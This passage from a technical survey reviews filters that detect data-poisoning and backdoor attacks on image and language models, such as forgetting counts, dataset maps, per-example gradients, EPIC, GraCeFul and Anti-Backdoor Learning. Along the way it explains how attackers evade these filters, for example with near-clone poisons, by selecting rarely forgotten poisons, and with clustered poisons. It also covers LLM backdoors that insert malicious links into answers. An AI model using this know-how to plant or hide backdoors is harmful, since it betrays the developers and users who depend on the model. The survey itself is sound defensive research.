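| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00008 |

As the triggered input gets closer to the poisons, the attack reaches full strength and the spike almost disappears. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime and describes such attacks as provably undetectable by spectral methods. The effect does not occur with a linear model.

In the proof, "undetectable" refers only to the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. That curvature describes the whole model and does not by itself identify which training points to delete. The proof also assumes that the poisons form one tight cluster and that they, not the clean data, determine the prediction and its slope at the triggered input. The poisons are dirty-label, so a reviewer could still spot the wrong labels.

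Granziol's experiments on real networks support part of the theory. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, backdoors became effective at lower poison rates than those at which the trigger appeared in the main direction of curvature. In some models, the trigger then seemed to vanish from that direction as the poison rate rose because it had moved to another, though the attack still worked. In one CIFAR-10 model with 1% poison, the trigger closely matched the second direction (squared cosine 0.94), so a defender who checked only the first would have missed it. In a few examples, Granziol also found that a trigger that slightly warps the image was harder for people to see but easier to find by curvature.

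The assumption that hides the spike might also expose the poisons, because the proximity rule of Gulciftci and Gursoy looks for large groups of nearly identical points. In Granziol's CIFAR-10 network, triggered images from the nine other classes had 0.4 to 0.9 times the feature-space spread of clean images from the same classes. However, training also pulls clean images of a class together, so a defender would have to distinguish a tight group of poisons from a tight group of clean images.

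## Forgetting events and dataset maps, 2019–2026

Most of the filters described so far assess each training point using the model at a single moment, usually the end of training. By then a large network may have fitted nearly every point, including the poison. Two studies instead recorded how a network's prediction on each example changed from epoch to epoch. They used ordinary data and looked for wrong labels and for examples that could be left out of training. Other researchers later used the same kind of record to look for poison.

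### Counting how often a network forgets

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, defined a forgetting event as a change from a correct answer at one check to a wrong answer at the next. If $a_i^t$ is 1 when the network gives example $i$ its label at check $t$, and 0 otherwise, the number of forgetting events over $T$ checks is

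$$F_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max(0,\; a_i^t - a_i^{t+1})$$

Suppose a network's answers on one training example over eight epochs are wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right. The answer changes from right to wrong after the third and fifth epochs, so the example has two forgetting events. A filter that checked only the finished network would miss this example because the last answer is right.

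Toneva and colleagues checked each example only when it came up for training, because checking all of them after every step would take too much computation. They ranked examples the network never learned as the most forgotten. The table shows how many examples the network learned and never forgot in any of five runs, and how much of the dataset they could delete, starting with the least forgotten examples, while maintaining test accuracy.

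| Dataset | Never forgotten | Could be deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with the pixels shuffled | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |

When 20% of the CIFAR-10 images were given random labels, the most forgotten images were the mislabelled ones, and every mislabelled image was either forgotten at least once or never learned. The ranking was repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between the forgetting counts from two runs.

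A high forgetting count doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In the original CIFAR-10, the most forgotten images included unusual but correctly labelled ones, such as a truck against a brown background. Toneva and colleagues deleted blocks of 5,000 images and found that accuracy fell more when the deleted images had higher counts, until the trend reversed among the most forgotten images, some of which seemed to harm the model. A filter that deletes often-forgotten examples therefore has to stop before it reaches the unusual examples the model needs.

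### A map with two coordinates

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used the probability that a model assigns to an example's label instead of a right or wrong answer. Over $E$ epochs, they computed the confidence and the variability:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

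An example's confidence and variability are its coordinates on a map of the dataset. Most examples have high confidence and low variability and are called "easy to learn". Those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous".

If a model assigns an example's label probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over four epochs, the confidence is 0.5 and the variability is 0.22, so the example is ambiguous. A backdoored example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.97 has a confidence of 0.95 and a variability of 0.03, which puts it among the easiest clean examples.

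Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the map on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense. When they flipped 1% of the labels and retrained the model, the flipped examples moved to lower confidence. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly on a balanced test. The test was easy because they had flipped only examples that were originally easy to learn.

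They also ran the classifier on the original data and had two people relabel 50 examples it flagged and 50 it did not. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

The map also identified redundant data. Training on the third of WinoGrande with the highest variability gave 78.7% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the full set and 73.3% for a random third. The third with the highest confidence gave only 69.4%. But a model trained on just the 17% with the highest variability did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones raised accuracy above chance.

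### The area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, also averaged over training, but used the network's raw output for each class. The margin is the output for the assigned label minus the highest output for any other label. If a network gives a bird labelled "dog" an output of 1 for "dog" and 4 for "bird", the margin is −3. Averaging it over $T$ epochs gives the score

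$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i\ne y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

where $z_i^{(t)}(x)$ is the output for class $i$ in epoch $t$. A low score suggests that similar images are pulling the network towards a different label.

To set the threshold, Pleiss and colleagues moved a random sample of the training images into an invented extra class. The network can fit these labels only by memorizing them, so their scores serve as a reference for mislabeled examples. The filter removes every other training image that scores at or below the 99th percentile of the sample's scores. A second run uses a different sample so that the filter can also test the images in the first one. Both runs stop early, before the network memorizes much, and together take about as much compute as one normal training run.

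With 40% random label errors in CIFAR-10, this filter reduced the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% when training on only the correctly labelled images. The defender doesn't need to know the error rate, which would solve a problem with TRIM and ITLM. But the threshold works only if poisons behave like images with arbitrary labels, and evidence suggests that backdoored images don't. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, the average margin of images with a trigger rose as the attacker added more of them, while that of clean images stayed the same.

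### Which poisons are hard to learn

In tests on ordinary data, randomly flipped labels usually land in the hard-to-learn region. Examples poisoned with a consistent backdoor trigger usually land in the easy-to-learn region, because the trigger always predicts the label. In *SEEP* (2024), He, Xu and colleagues inserted rare words such as "tq" into film-review sentences and labelled them all negative. Most of these poisons had high average confidence. For images, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) plots nine attacks, and in all of them the loss fell much faster on poisons than on clean examples.

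Some dirty-label poisons can have either high or low loss, depending on how long the model trains. In a test with 100 dirty-label poisons in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), deleting the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poisons. After too much training, the poisons also had low loss, and after too little, every example had high loss.

Clean-label poisons should mostly look like ordinary members of their class on a dataset map, for the same reason that their final loss is likely to be low. Turner's deliberately difficult images may again be an exception.

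### Filtering by forgetting counts

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, counted forgetting events for poisons to make attacks more efficient. They blended a faint trigger into CIFAR-10 images, gave them all the same label, and added one poison for every 20 clean images. The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisons, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports a similar result, with about 62% never forgotten.

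If a training set has 50,000 clean images and 2,500 poisons with these counts, removing every image that the network forgot at least twice would catch only about 420 of the poisons. Removing the images it never forgot would catch about 1,650, but the remaining poisons contribute most to the attack. When Xia and colleagues removed poisons in order, starting with the least forgotten, attack success hardly changed until 40% were gone, and it fell quickly only after 60%.

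The 2023 study also removed poisons in the opposite order, and the attack weakened sharply. A filter for often-forgotten examples could therefore weaken an attack more than its detection rate suggests. But the researchers in both studies knew which images were poisons and removed only those. A defender using the filter would also delete often-forgotten clean images, which Toneva and colleagues found especially useful for training.

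An attacker can exploit the same pattern. Xia and colleagues repeatedly replaced the least forgotten poisons with new ones and matched the attack success of randomly chosen poisons with 47% to 75% as many. They also found that adding more poisons barely changed how many the network forgot more than once. A filter that removes points forgotten more than once would therefore catch a smaller share of the poisons at higher poison rates.

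Forgetting counts are less informative when training is short. Each forgetting event requires a right answer followed by a wrong one, so an example can have at most one over three epochs. In a 2026 study of backdoors in models that detect defects in code, *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, no candidate poison had three or more forgetting events with any of the triggers. Probabilities give a finer record than right and wrong answers, which is useful for language models that train for only a few epochs.

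### SEEP: a few confident poisons lead to the rest

He and colleagues used a version of the map to find backdoors in text. Their filter, SEEP, works in five steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the suspect data, for three epochs in their tests, and record the probability of each example's label.
2. Score each example by the average of $1/(1-p)$ over the epochs.
3. Take the 1% of examples with the highest scores as seeds.
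4. Find the seeds' five nearest neighbours in the model's final hidden layer, add them to the suspects, and repeat. Stop when the newly added points lie too far outside the region that the seeds occupy.
5. Delete all the suspects and retrain.

The score in step 2 separates examples that an average would treat as almost equal. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99 average 0.960, and 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 average 0.963, but their SEEP scores are 70 and 370. When He and colleagues chose the seeds by average probability instead, a few seeds were clean, and the search spread from them to other clean data. In one test, the filter then deleted 88% of the clean examples instead of 0.5%.

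SEEP was tested with 20% poison on four datasets and compared with removing the same number of examples with the highest scores. One attack inserted a fixed sentence, and the other, LWS, used a trained model to replace words with synonyms. The table gives attack success rates on SST-2, which contains the film reviews, and QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The last column shows how often a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's answer by mistake.

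| | No filter | Highest scores only | SEEP | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, inserted sentence | 100.0% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| SST-2, LWS | 97.7% | 95.6% | 29.4% | 22.4% |
| QNLI, inserted sentence | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| QNLI, LWS | 99.2% | 48.8% | 15.6% | 13.4% |

Filtering on training dynamics alone stopped the inserted-sentence attack but not LWS, which uses synonyms as its trigger. He et al. suggest that the model takes longer to connect this subtler trigger with its label, so many LWS poisons do not look unusually easy to learn. SEEP could still find them because their hidden-layer representations lay close to those of the seed examples.

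Averaged over four attacks, SEEP missed between 0.3% and 2.4% of the poisons, depending on the dataset, while activation clustering missed at least 52%. SEEP wrongly removed between 0.4% and 13.4% of the clean examples, with little effect on accuracy. It did worst against LWS on OLID, a set of about 12,000 social media messages labelled as offensive or not. It caught 94% of the poisons there, which would have left about 150, and the attack still succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a model trained on clean data.

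SEEP also needs enough poison to supply the seeds. With 1% poison, it reduced LWS's success rate from 83.9% to 26.3% on SST-2 and from 95.1% to 29.6% on QNLI, but He and colleagues did not test lower rates. In a set of 100,000 examples, SEEP would select 1,000 seeds. If only 100 examples were poisoned, at least 900 of those seeds would be clean. In the language-model tests described earlier, fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough for a successful attack on a set of that size.

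### A model that learned the wrong labels

Forgetting counts, maps and margins are all computed while a model trains on the suspect labels. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured how much this matters for a nearest-neighbour label check like the one in Deep k-NN. They used FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels. On CIFAR-10, flipping 3% of the labels made the network misclassify 99.7% of the triggered images from one class.

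Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean example, which is 0.5 for guessing. In an attack meant to make the network classify dogs as cats, the neighbour check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned network. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model not trained on these labels, and 0.995 with features from a network of the original architecture trained on the correct labels. The poor features therefore came from the wrong labels, not the architecture.

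A record over all epochs may suffer less from this problem, because it includes the early epochs, before the network has fitted the wrong labels. It could still rank poisons well but protect the model poorly. Dey and Islam's filter measures how much better another class's centroid fits an image than the centroid of its assigned class. They compared it with Confident Learning, which looks for labels that contradict a model's predicted probabilities. Confident Learning had the higher AUROC on two of four class pairs, but the attack success rate after retraining was more than twice as high as with their filter.

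## Per-example gradients as a sign of poison, 2020–2026

Margins, dataset maps and forgetting counts describe how well a network predicts an example's label, but two examples with the same prediction can push the network's parameters in different directions. Several newer filters therefore use per-example gradients in deep networks, as SEVER did for simpler models.

### How a gradient relates to the loss

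The gradient of a network's last layer has a simple form. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that enters the last layer, $p$ the list of class probabilities that comes out, and $e_y$ a list with a 1 for the example's label and 0 elsewhere. If the loss is $-\log p_y$, as is usual for classifiers, the gradient is

$$G = (p - e_y)\,h^\top$$

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second describes the input. The length of $G$ is the length of one times the length of the other. When all the remaining probability goes to a single wrong class, the error has length $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$:

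| Probability of the label | Loss | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.40 |

If the lists $h$ are about equally long, ranking examples by gradient length gives the same order as ranking them by loss. A filter that deletes the examples with the longest last-layer gradients should therefore make mostly the same mistakes as a loss filter.

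A gradient's direction adds information that the loss does not contain. Suppose a network gives two frog photographs a probability of 0.5 for "frog" and 0.5 for "airplane", with last-layer inputs $h = (3,4)$ and $h = (4,-3)$. Their losses and gradient lengths are identical, but their gradients are perpendicular, because $3\cdot4 + 4\cdot(-3) = 0$. A small step that fits the last layer to the first photograph does not change the network's output for the second.

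### Gradient shaping

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) measured how poison gradients differ from clean ones on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The researchers laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added 100 of these images to 10,800 clean ones. While a linear model trained on the mixture, the average poison gradient was longer than the average clean one. The cosine similarity between the two was negative (1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions), so reducing the loss on the poisons tended to increase it on the clean images.

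To limit this, Hong and colleagues replaced each per-example gradient $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g\|}\right) + \text{noise}$$

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than $C$ but keeps its direction. With $C = 4$, a poison gradient of length 20 is cut to 4 while a clean one of length 2 is unchanged, so the poison gradient goes from ten times as long as the clean one to twice as long. Adding random noise makes their directions less distinct. Both steps come from differentially private training, but Hong and colleagues chose settings for their effect on poison, even when those settings gave no meaningful privacy.

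The defense worked best against a single clean-label poison made by feature collision and added during fine-tuning. On a linear model that sorts shoppers by their purchases, clipping cut attack success from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut attack success from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise gave the same attack success, and the network lost only 15%.

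When the attacker could add several poisons, clipping alone left attack success on the shopping data above 94%. Clipping only raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43, because many short gradients in one direction still add up. Adding enough noise reduced attack success to 7% for the linear model and 0% for a small network, but these models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy.

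Clipping also failed against Steinhardt and colleagues' indiscriminate attack because the poisons were repeated. With 40 poisons per 100 clean images, clipping at $C = 2$ increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Of the 4,320 poisons, 3,970 were the same picture of a coat. Against randomly flipped labels, clipping at $C = 4$ reduced the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%.

Hong and colleagues chose not to delete examples because they argue that filters depend on assumptions about the attack. Their measurements also don't show that filtering by gradient length would work. In the label-flipping test, the average poison gradient was about 2.5 times as long as the average clean one, but a filter must tell individual poison and clean gradients apart by length.

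### When poison gradients are long

The difference in length between poison and clean gradients can also disappear during training. Hong and colleagues put a small white square on 1% of the FashionMNIST images, labelled them "coat", and added them to the training data of a network that had already learned the clean images. At first the poison gradients were much longer than the clean ones. By the end of the 20 epochs, the length ratio and the cosine similarity had both moved close to zero, because learning the square conflicted little with what the network had already learned.

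For example, suppose the network first gives a shirt with the square a probability of 0.01 for "coat", and later 0.99. By the table above, the length of its error falls from 1.40 to 0.014. A clean coat with a steady probability of 0.8 has an error of length 0.28 throughout. The poison's error is five times as long as the clean image's at the start and a twentieth as long at the end. Deleting the examples with the longest gradients at the end would remove the clean coat before the poisoned shirt.

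Gradient length is a weaker sign of poison when a network starts from random weights. With ten classes, the network initially assigns every label a probability of about 0.1, so clean and poisoned examples both start with long gradients. If it learns the trigger quickly, the poison gradients may become the shortest without ever having been the longest. The best time to measure length is after a model has learned the task but before it trains on the suspect data, which requires a model the defender trusts.

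### EPIC: dropping isolated gradients

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduced EPIC, a filter that runs during training and looks for gradients with no close neighbours. The paper first tested which poisons an attack needs, using 500 gradient-matching poisons. These are images whose combined gradients imitate that of a mislabelled target. A search for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed found that it needed only about 8% of the poisons when the network was trained from scratch. The Bullseye Polytope attack needed about 90% of its poisons when the defender retrained only the last layer.

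Yang and colleagues call these the effective poisons. They argue that most images cannot match the target's gradient within the permitted pixel changes, particularly when the gradient covers the whole network. The few images that can match it start from different photographs, so their gradients take different paths towards the target's. For a while, these gradients resemble neither those of their own class nor each other. The gradients of ineffective poisons stay in larger groups.

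At different times in training, the effective poisons lay within the poison's class, within the target's class or on the boundary between them, and they were not the examples with the highest loss or lowest confidence. When Yang and colleagues instead dropped high-loss or low-confidence examples, at two thresholds each, they removed more clean data and failed to eliminate the effective poisons.

EPIC works as follows:

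1. Train on all the data for a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Compute an approximate gradient for every example.
3. In each class, choose a fixed number of representative examples, called medoids, so that the total distance from every example to its nearest medoid is as small as possible. A greedy search does this approximately. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid, and drop each medoid that has no example assigned to it except itself.
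5. Train on the remaining data for a few epochs, then return to step 2.

Suppose the gradients of seven examples are single numbers: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5. The best three medoids are 0.1, 1.1 and 5. The first two represent three examples each, and EPIC drops the example at 5. A fourth medoid could be 0, which would represent only itself, so EPIC would drop a clean example too. If the attacker had placed a second poison at 5.1, EPIC with three medoids would have kept both poisons because they would share a medoid.

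In the gradient matching tests, most of the effective poisons were isolated by epoch 10 and most of the rest by epoch 20. When the defender retrained only the last layer, one or two epochs were enough. Waiting longer might make the poisons harder to find, since their gradients would lie close together once they had all reached the target's gradient.

### What EPIC guarantees, and what it achieved

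Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ after $t$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \le (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) + \frac{\rho\,(2\nabla_{\max} - \rho)}{2\mu}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla_{\max}$ is a limit on the length of the full gradient, and $\rho$ is the largest change in that length from dropping examples. The constant $\mu$ comes from an assumption that the gradient stays long wherever the loss is high, $\frac{1}{2}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2 \ge \mu\mathcal{L}$. The first term shrinks with every step. The second comes from filtering and is zero if dropping examples does not change the gradient.

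This bound concerns how well the model continues to learn, and $\mathcal{L}$ covers all the training data, including the poison. The bound does not limit attack success, and the evidence that EPIC stops attacks comes from experiments.

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. The table shows results against the gradient matching attack for models trained from scratch for 200 epochs, averaged over 100 poisoned datasets that the attack's designers published. The percentage after EPIC is the share of data chosen as medoids.

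| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 2 h 33 min |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 80.71% | 1 h 23 min |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

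Using more medoids isolates more clean examples, so accuracy falls as protection improves. The runs with more medoids were faster because they trained on less data.

EPIC no longer reduced accuracy when the defender started from a trained network. Against Bullseye Polytope, it reduced attack success from 86% to 1% when only the last layer was retrained, and from 80% to 0% when all layers were. Clean accuracy rose by about 0.1 points in both cases. In training from scratch on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, EPIC lowered accuracy by 4.3 points and reduced attack success from 40% to 0% on ten poisoned datasets. EPIC was least successful against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor whose training images do not contain the trigger. Attack success fell from 78.5% to 11.6%, and accuracy from 94.4% to 88.3%.

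None of these attacks was designed against EPIC. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would need to produce clusters of effective poisons to evade it, as in the example with 5 and 5.1. They argue that making poisons follow similar paths throughout training would take too much computation, but leave open whether a better choice of starting images could do it.

*COLLIDER* (2022) also uses approximate gradients to choose representative examples, but trains only on those it selects. It also removes points with a high local intrinsic dimension, a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Its tests covered backdoors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* keeps the images and adds noise to them, on the grounds that poisons create sharp regions of high training loss that the noise can smooth out.

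### Length, shared direction and isolation

A length filter, a shared-direction filter such as SEVER and an isolation filter such as EPIC make different mistakes. Their definitions imply roughly the following:

| Poisons in the training set | Length | Shared direction | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered examples with wrong labels that the network fits badly | finds them | misses them | finds them |
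| Many gradients of ordinary length pointing the same way | misses them | finds them | misses them |
| A few gradients of ordinary length, each unlike the others | misses them | misses them | finds them |
| Trigger images that the network has already learned | misses them | misses them | misses them |

In the last case, the poison gradients and those of well-fitted clean images are all close to zero, so the time of measurement matters even for filters that ignore gradient length.

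### The cost of a gradient for every example

Ordinary training computes the average gradient of a batch and doesn't store each example's gradient. EPIC's experiments used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, so storing a full gradient for each of 50,000 images would take about 2.2 terabytes at four bytes per number.

Yang and colleagues instead compute the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer. This gradient is a list of a few hundred numbers and takes barely more computation than the loss. The difference between two full gradients is at most a constant times the difference between these short ones. Two examples with close short gradients therefore have close full gradients, but an example whose short gradient is isolated may not have an isolated full gradient.

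In the language model Llama-2-7B, the output layer alone, which scores each possible next token (a word or word fragment), has 131 million parameters. Filters for fine-tuning data compress this layer's gradient drastically before comparing examples.

### GraCeFul: clustering language-model gradients

GraCeFul, introduced by Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, filters the data before fine-tuning starts. It measures gradients on a model that has not seen the suspect data, when a trigger should still be unfamiliar. The method has four steps:

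1. Compute the output-layer gradient for each training example.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of slowly and rapidly varying patterns, and keep the slowest 1/64 of them.
3. Compress the result to 32 numbers and group the examples into two clusters.
4. Delete the smaller cluster.

GraCeFul relies on the idea that a backdoor maps many inputs to one response, which is simpler than ordinary question answering and shows up in the slowly varying patterns of each example's gradient. Wu and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets, three kinds of trigger and 10% poison. Attack success was between 82% and 99% without a defense. GraCeFul reduced it to 0% in all 12 settings, mostly with little change in clean accuracy. It caught at least 98.4% of the poisons on three datasets and 87% to 89% on WebQA, where the backdoor failed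 even though some poisons remained.

Filtering one dataset took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning and 114 for CUBE, an older filter that clusters the model's internal vectors. Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the output layer, but when the filter used gradients from the first layer, the backdoor still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

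The last step assumes that poison is the minority, and it deletes a cluster even if the dataset is clean. Accuracy fell sharply at poison rates above 30%. Storing the gradients also takes a lot of memory.

### The spread of a single gradient

*GradSentry* avoids clustering by scoring each output-layer gradient separately. It takes the first eighth of the rows and columns and computes the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient extends in 16 perpendicular directions. If $p_j$ is the share of the $j$-th value in their sum, the score is

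$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

A gradient with one dominant direction scores near 0, and one spread evenly over all 16 directions scores 1. Seven equal values score 0.70, which is the filter's default threshold, but the filter normally sets the threshold at the lowest point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores.

In 16 tests on the same four datasets with 10% poison, it caught every poisoned example, and attack success fell to 0%. On WebQA, it deleted more clean examples than GraCeFul did. Its F1 score there, which combines the share of poisons caught with the share of deletions that are poison, was 70% to 73%, compared with about 94% for GraCeFul. Since it caught every poison, an F1 of 71.5% means that about 44% of the deleted examples were clean. Above 50% poison, its average F1 was 98.8%, while GraCeFul and CUBE fell to 50% or below. It took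 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

The researchers attribute the spread to poisons having to preserve normal behaviour and encode the trigger at once, but a simpler reason may be that a longer answer with many unexpected words raises the score by itself. The gradient of a text is a sum of one term $(p_t - e_{y_t})h_t^\top$ per token, so if the loss covers only the answer, the gradient for a four-token answer has at most four non-zero singular values and a score of 0.5. In all these attacks, the poison added the same phrase, an invitation to click a malicious link, to a normal answer. The GraCeFul tests used the same phrase, which may also have made the poison gradients easier to cluster. A backdoor that swaps one short answer for another would be a harder test for both filters.

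### Comparing gradients with known bad behaviour

A defender who knows what behaviour to prevent can look for training examples whose gradients point towards it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies this to fine-tuning data that weakens a model's safety training, whether or not anyone planted it. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen by gradient, raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

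Reddy and colleagues scored each example by how well its gradient aligned with those of unsafe responses. Influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a given example, also correct for the curvature of the loss. Reddy's team dropped this correction because they only needed to rank the examples. They used the last four blocks of the network and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs.

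The first experiment tested whether gradients link insecure code to the broadly harmful answers that models can give after training on it. It compared 6,000 insecure code examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. Both models had already been trained on the insecure code, and they generated the harmful answers themselves.

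Reddy and colleagues then removed the 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, that aligned best with unsafe responses. Training on the rest reduced the success of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% on three model families and largely preserved the models' abilities. The method needs examples of the bad behaviour, which a defender would usually lack for a hidden backdoor. Gradients also did not always carry over from one model's responses to another's.

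## Removing the points learned too early, 2021–2026

Ordinary training already computes a loss for every example, so a filter that uses losses needs far less computation than one that compares gradients. In 2018, Shen and Sanghavi used early losses to delete the points a network fitted worst. In 2021, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* instead proposed looking for poison among the points the network fits best after a few epochs.

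### Learned within two epochs

Each 2021 test used one of nine backdoor attacks to poison 10% of CIFAR-10. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisons was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean images fell slowly. The network learned the other three (a pattern of faint stripes, feature collision and a "latent" backdoor with an optimized trigger) more slowly, but still faster than clean images. Poison loss generally fell fastest for the attacks with the highest final success rates. A trigger is a shortcut that always predicts the label, and here the network saw that association in 5,000 images.

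*Anti-Backdoor Learning* argues against deleting the images with the lowest loss after an early epoch, such as the fifth. The loss curves show averages, so some poisons still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too. In a test with a small grid pattern as the trigger, only 26% of the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs were poisons.

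### Holding the loss at a threshold

The method therefore changes the early training to keep the two groups apart. It replaces the loss $\ell$ of each example with

$$\ell' = \operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold, set to 0.5 in the main tests. While an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training raises it again. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the label, so the network never becomes very confident about clean images.

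If the rule worked perfectly on every example, no loss would stay below 0.5. Poisons still fall below 0.5 because their loss drops too quickly for the reversal to stop it. With the rule in place, the 500 lowest-loss images in the grid test were all poisons.

The full method takes 100 epochs:

1. Train for 20 epochs with the modified loss.
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on all the data for 60 epochs, to recover accuracy.
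4. For the last 20 epochs, take very small steps that lower the loss on the other examples and raise it on the isolated ones.

The last step minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{rest}}\,\ell \;-\; \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{isolated}}\,\ell$$

### What 500 isolated images can do

The method isolates 500 images from a training set of 50,000 that contains 5,000 poisons. Even if all 500 are poisons, 4,500 remain among the other 49,500 images, so deleting the 500 only lowers the poison rate from 10% to 9.1%. When the researchers deleted the isolated images and trained a network from scratch, the grid backdoor still worked 100% of the time. Training against the same 500 images reduced that to 3%.

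So few are enough probably because the formula gives each average a total weight of 1, however many images it covers. The 4,500 remaining poisons make up 9.1% of their average, so they train the network to respond to the trigger with a weight of 0.091. The 500 isolated poisons train it not to with a weight of 1, about 11 times as much. All the poisons share one trigger and one label, so whatever the network unlearns from the isolated images also applies to the rest.

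Deletion requires removing much more of the data. When the researchers removed 20% of it, or 10,000 images, and retrained on the rest, attack success fell to 11.2%, but at least half of the deleted images were clean. The method proposed in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* scores points like a filter but trains on the highest-ranked ones instead of discarding them.

The main test on CIFAR-10 used ten attacks. Without a defense, they succeeded 97.7% of the time on average.

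| Attack | Trigger | Attack success with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small grid | 3.0% |
| Trojan | Watermark | 3.8% |
| Blend | Random pattern over the whole image | 16.2% |
| Dynamic | Different pattern for each image | 18.5% |
| SIG | Faint stripes, clean-label | 0.1% |
| Turner's clean-label attack | Grid on images that are hard to classify | 0.0% |
| Feature collision | Optimized pixel changes | 0.1% |
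| DFST | Change of visual style | 5.3% |
| Latent backdoor | Optimized pattern | 0.1% |
| Composite | Mixture of ordinary image features | 29.8% |

The average is 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, slightly better than the 83.6% of the undefended networks but over four points below the 89.1% of a network trained on clean data. On an unpoisoned dataset, the method lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, although it trained the network against 500 clean images.

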